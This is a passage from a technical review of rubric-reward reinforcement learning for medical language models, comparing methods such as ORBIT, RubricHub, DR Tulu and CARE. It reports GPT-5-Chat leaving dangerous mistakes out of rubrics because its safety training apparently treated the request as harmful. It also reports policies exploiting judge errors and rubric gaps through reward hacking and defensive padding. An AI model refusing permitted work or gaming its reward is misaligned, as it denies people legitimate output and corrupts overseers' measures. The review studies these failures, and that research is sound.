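| None | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| 2,000 | 27.5 | 20.2 |
| 8,000 | 33.6 | 25.9 |
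| 28,000 | 37.3 | 30.2 |

(With a different setting, gpt-oss-120B gave the untrained policy 7.2, the figure in the filtering experiment.)

The best result is above the 34.7 that Baichuan reported for M2, which has eight times as many parameters. Several small medical models scored 0 on the same test. Wang and colleagues point out that these models had mostly learned from structured questions with set answers, which give little practice in gathering information over a conversation or telling a patient what to watch for.

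Both columns rise steadily with more data, but the main results are about seven points higher. One reason is that Wang and colleagues selected the main models from several restarts. Choosing the best of several runs tends to inflate the score, especially if the choice depends on the test conversations. The choice of judge probably explains more of the difference. GPT-4.1 scored the same model, M2, at 34.5, while gpt-oss-120B scored it at 29.4. The two judges scored the untrained policy about equally, so the gap seems to arise in models trained on rubric rewards.

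In the single runs, the policy improved as larger datasets gave it more variety and less repetition. At 100 dialogues per step, 500 steps use 50,000 dialogues, counting repeats, so the policy trained on each dialogue about 24 times in the smallest set but fewer than twice in the largest. The larger sets also covered more fields of medicine, and the results don't separate the effect of this broader coverage from that of the number of dialogues.

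In a statistical check on 200 of the Hard conversations, the model trained on 2,000 dialogues improved from 8.0 to 19.1, a gain of 11.1 points with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8 to 15.2. The gain on the full test was 20.5 points, well outside that interval, although Wang and colleagues say the two results agree. For both numbers to be right, the model must have gained about 23 points on average on the other 800 conversations, twice as much as on these 200. Either the 200 were unusual, or the two comparisons differed in some way besides their size. Both show a clear improvement over the untrained policy, but the size of that improvement is much less certain than the full-test result suggests.

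Wang and colleagues also compared ORBIT with imitation. They had M2 answer the 2,000 training dialogues and trained a copy of the small policy to reproduce those answers, which raised its score on the same 200 conversations by 6.3 points. ORBIT scored another 4.7 points higher, but the interval for that difference ran from −1.2 to 10.5, so ORBIT might be no better than copying M2. Ye and colleagues had found that imitating HealthBench's ideal answers sharply lowered their policy's score, but M2's answers already reflected training with rubric rewards.

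Imitation and ORBIT worked best together. When the policy was trained on M2's answers at a low learning rate before ORBIT's reinforcement learning, it scored 25.2 with gpt-oss-120B as the judge, against 20.2 without the imitation. Training on the same answers at a learning rate a hundred times higher removed almost all of this benefit. The policy had learned a fixed template, with repetitive formatting that ignored the details of the case. For a patient with signs of stomach bleeding, it wrote 450 tokens of boilerplate. More than 72% of its rollouts followed this template during reinforcement learning, so rewards barely varied within most groups.

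Wang and colleagues also claim that ORBIT taught the policy new behaviour rather than just making its best answers more frequent. They sampled 40 answers to each dialogue in the main set and kept the best. The most common best score was about 0.65 for the untrained policy and above 0.85 for the trained one. The trained policy also met many criteria at least once that the untrained one never met. But a policy that meets a criterion in 1% of its answers has only a 33% chance of meeting it at least once in 40, so the untrained policy may have been capable of meeting criteria that it never met in the sample. The test also used the training dialogues and the same judge that had supplied the rewards, so a policy that had learned what the judge tends to score highly would do well too.

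### What the answers gained and lost

The scores on HealthBench's five axes show where the improvement came from. All the scores below are from gpt-oss-120B.

| Axis | Before training | 2,000 dialogues | 8,000 dialogues | 8,000 with restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.5 | 23.8 | 34.8 | 37.1 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 10.9 | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy | 19.7 | 24.0 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| Instruction following | 47.9 | 46.9 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
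| Communication quality | 57.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 | 42.5 |

Completeness rose by over 33 points and accuracy by about six, though accuracy rose by only 1.3 points on the 200 conversations in the statistical check. The trained policy improved mostly by covering more of what the physicians listed, and its medical statements are only a little more reliable.

A reply that covers more can still be what a patient needs. In one Hard conversation, a woman who gave birth a month ago describes severe mood swings every day. The untrained policy's reply was kind and reassuring but didn't ask about self-harm or suggest professional help. The trained policy's reply was also supportive, and it met three criteria that the first reply missed.

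| Criterion | Weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises calling emergency services if she has thoughts of harming herself or others | +10 | no | yes |
| Fails to give that advice | −10 | yes | no |
| Advises an appointment with a doctor | +10 | no | yes |
| Advises keeping a record of symptoms | +6 | no | yes |
| **Points from these four criteria** | | **−10** | **26** |

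Twenty of the 36 points come from a single piece of advice, which both earns a bonus and avoids a penalty. The weighting is easy to defend in this case. Across the test, the score for emergency referrals rose from 6.6 to 29.6 with restarts, so better safety advice accounts for some of the improvement.

Communication quality fell at every step, by 15 points in all. Wang and colleagues call the decline slight and cite a drop of 8.2 points, measured on the 200 conversations in the statistical check for the model trained on 2,000 dialogues. They blame the negative criteria, saying the policy avoided penalties by writing longer answers and hedging defensively. Without filtering, the average answer grew from about 560 tokens at step 50 to 2,288 at the end of the run. The strictest criterion filter reduced the final length to 1,794 tokens, but these answers scored lower on communication than the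 unfiltered ones (50.0 against 53.3), so length can't be the only problem.

Wang and colleagues defend the longer answers by arguing that missing a warning sign is more dangerous than being wordy. That is true of any single warning sign, but a frightened parent may also miss the advice to go to hospital if it comes after a thousand tokens on feeding and thermometers. The researchers propose adding criteria that penalise wordiness, much as Baichuan had added a bonus for short answers.

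One theme, response depth, hardly improved, scoring 0 before training and 0.2 after the restart. Wang and colleagues suggest that the task is too demanding for a 4-billion-parameter model. The trained policy's long answers may also have lowered the score, but clipping scores at 0 would hide any such decline.

Wang and colleagues also report in their ICML abstract that the same pipeline improved instruction following on InfoBench, a general test. After the medical training, however, the policy's instruction-following score on HealthBench-Hard fell by about two points.

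### Why the examples mattered

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write criteria without retrieved examples. After 200 training steps, the resulting policy scored 10.69, compared with 17.89 with retrieval. Most of the gain from training therefore depended on the examples.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to specificity. Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 fell back on stock criteria, such as one on clear and concise language that it repeated word for word across cases. Near-duplicates of criteria from other dialogues made up 1.29% of criteria without retrieval and 0.08% with it. Even by a much looser standard of similarity, only 6.38% of the criteria written without retrieval resembled one from another dialogue. Repetition this rare is unlikely to account for the seven-point difference. The retrieved rubrics also show DeepSeek-R1 what HealthBench's physicians cared about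 and how they weighted it, and the test scores answers by the same priorities.

Scores also depended on which model wrote the rubrics, even with identical instructions and examples. Policies trained on rubrics from DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a little over 20, compared with 17.5 for gpt-oss-120B's rubrics and 12.3 for GPT-5-Chat's. The policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics scored 10.0, barely above the untrained policy. When Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric writers, the results had differed by only about three points.

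Wang and colleagues read GPT-5-Chat's rubrics to find out what was wrong. The model tended not to list dangerous mistakes, such as recommending an anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient with suspected bleeding in the gut, apparently because its safety training made it treat the request as harmful. Its rubrics therefore mostly described general good behaviour. This suggests that specific negative criteria are useful, unlike the pitfall criteria that Gunjal and colleagues suspected were too generic. But GPT-5-Chat's positive criteria were vague too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative ones.

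### Checking the judge and the criteria

Wang and colleagues then varied the judge that supplied the rewards and kept gpt-oss-120B as the final grader. They had separately measured how well each judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on about 2,400 criteria, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two judges agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given each judge's rate of yes answers. A $\kappa$ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

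| Judge during training | Agreement with GPT-4.1 ($\kappa$) | Training steps | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 0.235 | 200 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 200 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.415 | 200 | 17.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.585 | 140 | 17.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger judges consistently lead to better policies. Among the Qwen models, this holds if "stronger" means larger. But Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often than Qwen3-30B did, and training with Qwen3-8B as the judge still produced a worse policy.

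GRPO needs a judge that can rank several answers to the same dialogue, but the agreement test used only one answer per dialogue, so it may have measured the wrong skill. Qwen3-30B was also grading its own answers, since it had written all the answers in the test. Even the smallest judge nearly doubled the policy's score, from 7.2 to 13.6, which is encouraging for laboratories that can't afford a large one.

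Wang and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.999 for six judges together, which is almost certainly a mistake. Alpha is another measure of agreement, and this value would mean that the judges almost never differed, yet $\kappa$ between pairs of them averaged only 0.439. Wang and colleagues attribute the high alpha to the uneven numbers of yes and no verdicts, but alpha corrects for uneven numbers much as $\kappa$ does. The $\kappa$ figure, which they also regard as more cautious, is the better guide.

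A physician checked 60 dialogues that Wang and colleagues had picked because the judges disagreed about them. The physician considered 90.7% of the 686 criteria clinically meaningful. The policy would also have earned or lost points on the other 64 or so, roughly one per dialogue. Even a meaningful criterion can have the wrong weight, and a rubric made entirely of meaningful criteria can still omit the most important one.

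The physician also marked which criteria the answers met. Gpt-oss-120B agreed with 79.6% of these verdicts, compared with about 52% expected by chance ($\kappa$ = 0.578). That agreement is respectable for deliberately difficult cases, and it may well be higher on ordinary ones. But gpt-oss-120B was the grader in the development tests, and these figures don't apply to the smaller Qwen model that assigned the rewards.

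### Examples and test from the same benchmark

The retrieved examples and the test questions both come from HealthBench, so a high score could partly reflect familiarity with the test. Wang and colleagues kept the Hard conversations out of the examples and told DeepSeek-R1 not to copy. They also looked for near-duplicates between the two parts of HealthBench. For each conversation $n$ outside the Hard subset $\mathcal H$, they computed

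$$S_Q(n)=\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \text{sim}(n,h)$$

where sim compares how often short sequences of three to five characters occur in the two prompts. They did the same for the rubrics. Very few conversations had both a prompt at least 0.90 similar and a rubric at least 0.80 similar to one in the Hard subset, so the examples contain hardly any copies of test questions.

Because this method detects shared wording, it can easily miss questions that mean the same thing but are phrased differently. "My six-week-old feels hot" and "Newborn with a temperature of 38.5, what now?" have few character sequences in common, yet a physician would write nearly the same criteria for both. The check also compares only the examples with the test, not the criteria that DeepSeek-R1 wrote from those examples.

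As a second piece of evidence, Wang and colleagues map the criteria so that those with similar meanings lie close together. Criteria from HealthBench Consensus form tight clusters, while those from the Hard subset are scattered. The researchers infer that the policy is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising the examples. But Consensus reuses only 34 criteria, so these would cluster whether or not anything had leaked.

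Neither control can rule out that the policy learned the test's conventions. Physicians from the same project wrote the rubrics in both parts, and similarity scores were much higher for rubrics than for prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics share templates. They describe their result as success on new prompts within a common rubric framework and don't claim it would hold for completely different kinds of rubrics.

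The best evidence against leakage comes from an experiment that replaced the physicians' rubrics with examples written by four language models. Another model summarised these examples, and a filter compared them in pairs. After 140 training steps, the policy scored 15.60 with the synthetic examples and 15.34 with the physicians'. If the gain had depended on HealthBench's own rubrics, the synthetic examples should have done clearly worse. However, each score comes from one short run, and the final test was still HealthBench-Hard. The synthetic examples cost an estimated $4,000 per 1,000 criteria, compared with $50 for reusing HealthBench's, but the $50 excludes the cost of the original work by OpenAI's physicians.

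## Showing criteria to the model and rewriting them during training, from August 2025

ORBIT's filters remove criteria that the policy nearly always meets, but they don't help the policy learn to meet a criterion it always fails. If none of the policy's answers sends the feverish six-week-old to a doctor, the eight points for urgent assessment have no effect, and training ranks the answers by what they say about feeding and thermometers. A fixed rubric also goes out of date as the policy improves and develops faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

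Researchers have tried two remedies. One shows the policy the criteria during training so that it produces more answers worth rewarding. The other changes the criteria.

### Hints that disappear

In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) put criteria into the prompt as hints and later removed them. They call this rubric-scaffolded reinforcement learning, after the teaching practice of supporting learners and withdrawing that support as they improve.

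The policy writes $G=8$ answers to each prompt, and each answer comes with a different number of hints. For answer $i$, the share of the rubric that the policy sees is

$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}\times\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

where $t$ is the share of training completed. The second factor falls from 1 for the first answer to 0 for the last. With a rubric of 11 criteria, the eight answers start with 11, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 hints. This keeps the answers varied, which GRPO needs, and the judge grades all of them against the full rubric.

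The first factor withdraws the hints. Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 125 and $t_0$ to 0.2 for their main model, so this factor is 0.92 when 18% of training is complete, 0.5 at 20% and 0.08 at 22%. The hints therefore stop almost abruptly, although Zhou and colleagues describe the withdrawal as gradual. Over five passes through the data, the policy trains on each conversation about once with hints and four times without.

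The update raises or lowers the probability of an answer's words given only the patient's question, without the hints. A good answer that the policy wrote with the hints therefore becomes more likely when they are not shown.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 HealthBench conversations with the physicians' rubrics and tested it on the other 500, which was an ordinary sample rather than the Hard subset. GPT-4.1 graded the test.

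| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4 |
| Rubric reward, all criteria in the prompt throughout | 36.8 |
| Imitation of GPT-4.1's answers | 38.3 |
| Rubric reward, no hints | 52.0 |
| Rubric reward, hints withdrawn | 56.4 |
| Imitation, then rubric reward without hints | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then rubric reward with hints withdrawn | 56.9 |

The hints need to be withdrawn during training, because a policy that always practised with the criteria in view did much worse without them than one that had never seen them. Temporary hints added 4.4 points, but only 1.4 when the policy had first been trained by imitation, probably because imitation also gives it better answers to start from. Hints added 6.9 points on Qwen3-4B and 7.8 on Qwen3-30B, two newer models that started with higher scores. Medical knowledge changed little, with the main model's score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam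 questions, rising from 61.8 to 63.5.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that hints let the policy learn answers it could hardly have written before. They compared the average probability per token of each test answer before and after training. This probability more than doubled for 321 answers after training with hints, and for 45 after training without them. The mean ratio with hints was 5,425, but nearly all of that comes from a single answer with a ratio of 2.6 million. The medians still differ clearly, at 2.19 with hints and 1.46 without.

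### Learning from a copy that can read the rubric

In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge with the hints. They first measured how much a model improves when it can read the rubric. On medical prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 33 to 78 without any training. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it was shown which ones applied.

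Their method makes two copies of the model. The student sees only the prompt and writes one answer. The teacher, whose weights never change, sees the prompt and the rubric. It doesn't write anything. It reads the student's answer and, at every position, computes which token it would have chosen next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid q,y_{<n}),\ \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid q,R,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

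where $q$ is the prompt, $R$ the rubric, $N$ the length of the answer and $y_{<n}$ the part of it before token $n$. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Rezaei and colleagues also clip this quantity. Suppose the student has written "A baby this young should" and gives "see" a 20% chance of coming next and "rest" 80%. The teacher, which is shown the criterion on urgent assessment, gives "see" 70% and "rest" 30%. Then $D$ is about 0.13, and the update makes "see" more likely. If the rubric doesn't change the teacher's prediction for the next word, $D$ is 0 and the student learns nothing from that word. This signal is much more precise than GRPO's single advantage for the whole answer.

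However, the process never checks whether the finished answer meets the criteria. The student also can't learn to do anything the original model couldn't do when given the rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on four Qwen models. GRPO used 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as its judge, which required about a million judge calls for the 12,519 medical prompts. Self-distillation used one answer per prompt and no judge calls. GPT-5.4 graded the final answers. The table shows the gains over the untrained models, averaged across the four.

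| Medical test | GRPO with a judge | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training collection | +7.1 | +8.8 |
| HealthBench | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| **Average** | **+5.9** | **+6.1** |

Rezaei and colleagues call this parity, and the overall averages support this. But self-distillation did better on prompts like those it had trained on and worse on HealthBench, where one of the four models didn't improve. The results come from single runs, although three runs of one configuration differed by only about 0.4 points. GRPO with a stronger judge sometimes beat self-distillation. On Qwen-2.5-7B, self-distillation reached its best score with answers about half as long as GRPO's, which matters because rubric-trained medical answers tend to become long.

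The student also learned only part of what the teacher could do. Qwen-2.5-7B gained 12 points on the held-out prompts, about a quarter of the 45 points added by showing the model the rubric. *CoCA* (2026) uses the criteria both to compute a reward and to guide training token by token.

### Harder criteria before training starts

Hints help the policy reach criteria that are too hard, but they do nothing about criteria that are too easy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, dealt with these by writing more demanding rubrics in advance, for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. They built each rubric in three steps:

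- A language model drafts criteria from the prompt and a reference answer, following written principles such as testing one thing per criterion.
- Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce drafts this way, and a model merges them, removing duplicates and contradictions.
- A model compares two of the best available answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional rather than merely excellent.

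In programming, for instance, the last step might turn "Is the code correct?" into a requirement that the code also handle an unusual input quickly. The medical rubrics had over 30 criteria on average, about four times as many as Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics. Even a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored only about 0.6 on average, so models still had room to improve.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each version of the rubrics and tested it on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, a medical test that physicians validated.

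| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.1 alone, from a plain instruction | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With reference answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models' drafts merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The simplest rubrics produced 38 of the 43 points gained on HealthBench. The harder criteria added 1.2 points there and 3.9 on LLMEval-Med. Fine-tuning on high-scoring example answers before reinforcement learning raised the HealthBench score to 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5.

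Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and trained on the same questions again. The HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. This is good evidence that the rubrics themselves matter, but the gain could have come from the three steps, the number of criteria or the newer models that wrote them.

Li and colleagues' decision to leave out penalties for mistakes is risky in medicine. They did so because training with positive criteria alone gave 66.2 on HealthBench, while adding penalties lowered the score to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge, which often misread negative criteria, as Baichuan's had. But without penalties, an answer that tells a parent to wait at home loses no points unless a positive criterion happens to cover the same point.

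### New criteria from pairs of answers

Criteria written in advance can't anticipate everything a policy will learn to do. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) added criteria at every training step, based on what the policy was writing. Their paper, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, is an earlier Scale AI paper with the same lead author as the self-distillation work.

The paper illustrates the problem with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The only criterion awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers that mention this both earn nine points, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a correct but irrelevant fact about acids.

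For each prompt, the method samples eight answers from the current policy and eight from either the original model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into criteria with positive weights. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are merged. The reward for that step uses them along with the human-written criteria.

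Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Assume that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete set of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Let $g_U$ be the training update that the complete set would produce, $g_R$ the update from the actual rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

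The error in the update is at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the policy. Finding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit on the error. But the result covers only criteria that belong in the complete set, and the error can grow if o3-mini adds a bad one.

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 1,500 everyday prompts to compare several rewards. One alternative drew new criteria from single answers rather than pairs of answers. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference model's.

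| Reward | Held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| With criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| With criteria from pairs, original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| With criteria from pairs, previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

In the main result, AlpacaEval wins rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. After adjusting for length, the gain shrinks to two to four points, and training on the human rubrics alone shows no improvement over the untrained model. Much of the gain therefore came from longer answers. Pairs were clearly better than single answers on AlpacaEval but hardly better on the held-out rubrics.

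The instructions to o3-mini also forbid adding criteria from its own knowledge, so every new criterion must come from something in one of the two answers. This limits made-up criteria, but the method can't add a criterion for something that all the answers leave out. For example, if neither the current policy nor the comparison model ever recommends taking the baby to a doctor, no pair of answers will lead to a criterion that requires it.

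### Criteria from search results

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research a question on the web and write a report with citations. Before training, they ran a web search for each question and had a language model write criteria from the retrieved documents. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout training.

At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the policy's answers to a question and the sources the policy found, then writes additional criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information that appears in some of the answers. Negative criteria penalise bad behaviour, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

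To stop the list from growing, Shao and colleagues drop any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, rank the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keep only the top few. For a yes/no criterion with pass rate $p$, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.3 at 10% or 90%. This resembles ORBIT's filter, but it measures pass rates again as the policy changes and removes criteria that are too hard as well as those that are too easy.

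A criterion's importance does not affect its rank. If one of eight answers urges medical assessment and four ask about feeding, the standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.5, so the feeding criterion ranks higher. If no answer urges assessment, the assessment criterion drops out until GPT-4.1 proposes it again. This cannot happen to the criteria from the initial search, which is a good reason to keep a permanent set.

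After imitation training, the model averaged 53.9 on four tests of long answers. Reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics raised this average to 65.6 and the HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8. The final run used 27,000 processor-hours. But most of the gain didn't depend on the evolving criteria. Training with only the permanent criteria came within two points of training with evolving rubrics, averaged over three of the tests, though the gap widened as training went on.

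Shao and colleagues also compared fixed rubrics in shorter runs of 500 steps, starting from an earlier version of the model.

| Rubric | Average of four tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before these runs | 54.7 | 37.5 |
| One general instruction for all questions | 54.8 | 36.0 |
| Written without a search | 55.6 | 34.8 |
| Written from search results | 56.7 | 37.9 |

Search results improved the rubrics, especially for medical questions, where criteria written from the model's memory lowered the score. The model improved substantially on HealthBench only after much longer training.

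*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reports a failure of this method on a different task, with an open 9-billion-parameter model both writing and judging the criteria. When a prompt came up for the second time, the model copied two existing criteria word for word and gave them the opposite sign. An answer that met both versions of a criterion gained a point from one and lost a point from the other. Checking each criterion's standard deviation doesn't reveal this, because each one still separates the answers when considered alone. Shao and colleagues used the much larger GPT-4.1 in their main run. When they had an 8-billion-parameter model write and judge the criteria instead, the average after 1,000 steps was only 1.3 points lower, so such contradictions don't always do serious damage.

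### A memory of past changes

A system that looks only at the current answers may add a criterion to address a problem, remove it when the problem disappears, and have to add it again when the problem returns. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by giving the rubric writer a record of earlier training.

A language model first examines each answer for signs of reward hacking, flaws in the rubric and skills the policy should learn next. GPT-5.1 combines these reports into a summary of the training step, then retrieves recent summaries and older records of similar problems, including earlier rubric changes and their results. It uses this information to choose one of three kinds of update. A defensive update corrects bad behavior in the policy, a curriculum update raises the standard once the policy has mastered the easier criteria, and a maintenance update keeps the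 rubric stable.

Wu and colleagues describe a single active set of criteria, which applies either to all prompts or to one prompt. An update can add, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria. Updates run in the background while training continues, so the policy's answers may be scored with a rubric that is one version old.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions.

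| Method | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.7 |
| Gunjal and colleagues' fixed rubrics | 31.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues' temporary hints | 32.9 |
| *RubricHub* | 33.0 |
| AMARIS, one set for all prompts | 35.6 |
| AMARIS, one set per prompt | 36.0 |

The three-point gain over *RubricHub* is larger than the variation of about one point between repeated gradings of the same model, but Wu and colleagues don't report the variation between training runs. A single set of criteria did almost as well as one per prompt, although general criteria had done much worse in earlier studies. Unlike those fixed criteria, this set could change in response to the policy's weaknesses. It also changed more often than the per-prompt rubrics, each of which could change only after its prompt had come up again.

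Temporary hints scored 56.4 in Zhou and colleagues' experiment but 32.9 in Wu and colleagues', with the same base model. The tests weren't identical, but the training data probably explains much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues trained on HealthBench conversations and physicians' rubrics, while Wu and colleagues say they retrained earlier methods where possible, presumably on Gunjal and colleagues' questions. Scores from the two settings aren't directly comparable.

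### Contrast with a strong answer

In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise online elicitation and DR Tulu for comparing the policy's answers only with other answers from the same or a similar model. Differences between two such answers may be accidental, and a trick that appears in all of them may go unnoticed. Their remedy is a fixed, high-quality answer to each prompt, called an anchor. GPT-4.1 is shown the rubric when it writes the anchor, and two other models must approve the anchor before it enters the training set.

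At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the anchor. That answer is the likeliest to be exploiting the rubric, and training will encourage it most. For every criterion that the answer meets, the judge asks whether it does so in substance, as the anchor does. If not, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. As in Huang and colleagues' method, breaking such a ban cancels the whole reward:

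$$r_{\text{veto}}(y)=r(y)\prod_{k\in\text{bans}}s_k(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the share of all criteria that answer $y$ meets, and $s_k(y)$ is 1 if it respects ban $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge finds no trick, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and makes this into a sharper criterion. The better answer can be the policy's own, so the anchor doesn't limit how good the policy can become.

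This would help in the case of the baby's fever, because an anchor that tells the parent to go to hospital reveals the omission even when every answer from the policy leaves out that advice. However, the veto means that one mistaken ban, or one misreading by the judge, reduces a good answer's reward to zero.

Li and colleagues tested the method on general instructions rather than medicine, with Qwen2.5-7B as the main policy. They report that *CARE* got the best results among the methods they compared on three public tests, including FollowBench. It was also the only method whose win rate against GPT-4.1's anchor answers kept rising through 300 training steps. The public tests are better evidence than the win rate, which particularly favors *CARE* because its criteria also come from comparisons with GPT-4.1's answers. They compared *CARE* with online elicitation but not with DR Tulu's method.

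### Keeping new criteria close to the experts' intent

A language model that rewrites the criteria can gradually replace the experts' priorities with its own. The simplest protection is to keep the original criteria, as online elicitation does with the human-written rubrics and DR Tulu does with the criteria from its first search. But the original criteria can still lose influence as others are added. On everyday prompts, online elicitation adds about eight criteria to an average of ten, so with equal weights, the criteria written by o3-mini would account for more than 40% of the points.

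Adding criteria can change which answer scores highest. In the fever example, answer A earned 13 points for urging assessment and asking about feeding, while C earned eight without mentioning a doctor. Suppose a model adds two criteria worth four points each, one for tips on keeping the baby comfortable and one for explaining what different temperatures mean, and only C meets them. C now has 16 points and beats A, even though the physician's criteria are unchanged. A low enough cap on the total weight of new criteria would prevent this reversal. Limiting their number, as DR Tulu does, helps less if each one can carry a large weight.

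*CARE*'s anchors offer a different kind of protection because each new criterion must reflect a real difference from an answer that was checked in advance. But the checkers were mostly language models, and criteria based on an anchor that omits an emergency referral would omit it too. AMARIS's memory makes rubric changes more consistent but doesn't ensure that they are medically correct.

Rezaei and colleagues' test on held-out human rubrics is the most direct evidence on drift, because those rubrics contained none of the added criteria. If o3-mini had pulled the policy away from what people wanted, the score should have fallen. It rose from 61.0 to 63.2 on everyday prompts, and from 39.2 to 41.5 on science and mathematics problems with experts' rubrics. The average results are reassuring, but the test can't detect harm that the human rubrics don't cover either. None of the four methods that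 change criteria during training has human experts check each new criterion, as Baichuan did for M3. In medicine, this check would be the most obvious protection to add.

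## How trained models exploited rubric rewards, May and June 2026

A rising reward during training can mean that the answers are improving or that the policy is learning what the judge will accept. Telling the two apart requires grading the answers again with judges that were not used in training. A team at Scale AI did this in May 2026 and found that policies gained points both from the judge's mistakes and from gaps in the rubrics.

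### A second opinion during training

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using *RubricHub* rubrics and 16 rollouts per prompt. In each field they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as judge and another with gpt-oss-120B. GPT-4o-mini was a realistic choice because Gunjal and colleagues had used it for their main experiments.

Three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policies' answers to 300 test prompts from successive points in training. This panel followed the same grading instructions as the training judge, but its verdicts never affected the reward, so the policies could not learn to exploit the panel's particular weaknesses.

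Before training, the team had several candidate judges grade the untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The team then counted how often each judge disagreed with the panel's majority verdict on a criterion.

| Judge | Agrees with panel, medicine | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly refuses, medicine | Wrongly credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
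| gpt-oss-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% |

The team reports false positives, or wrongly credited criteria, as a share of all verdicts, including those on criteria the answers met. This makes the judges look stricter than they are. In a later test, the untrained model met only about 29% of the rubric by weight. If the answers here met a similar share, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited roughly half of the medical criteria they failed.

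ORBIT's rewards came from a judge in the same model family. Wang and colleagues identify it as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, but the Scale AI team gives only the family name for its own judge. The two may be different versions, so the 37.1% figure may not apply to ORBIT. ORBIT's judge still seems to have been weak. In ORBIT's own tests, the judge's scores for whole answers were about twice as far from GPT-4.1's as gpt-oss-120B's were, and it also agreed less with GPT-4.1 on single criteria.

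### The exploitation rate

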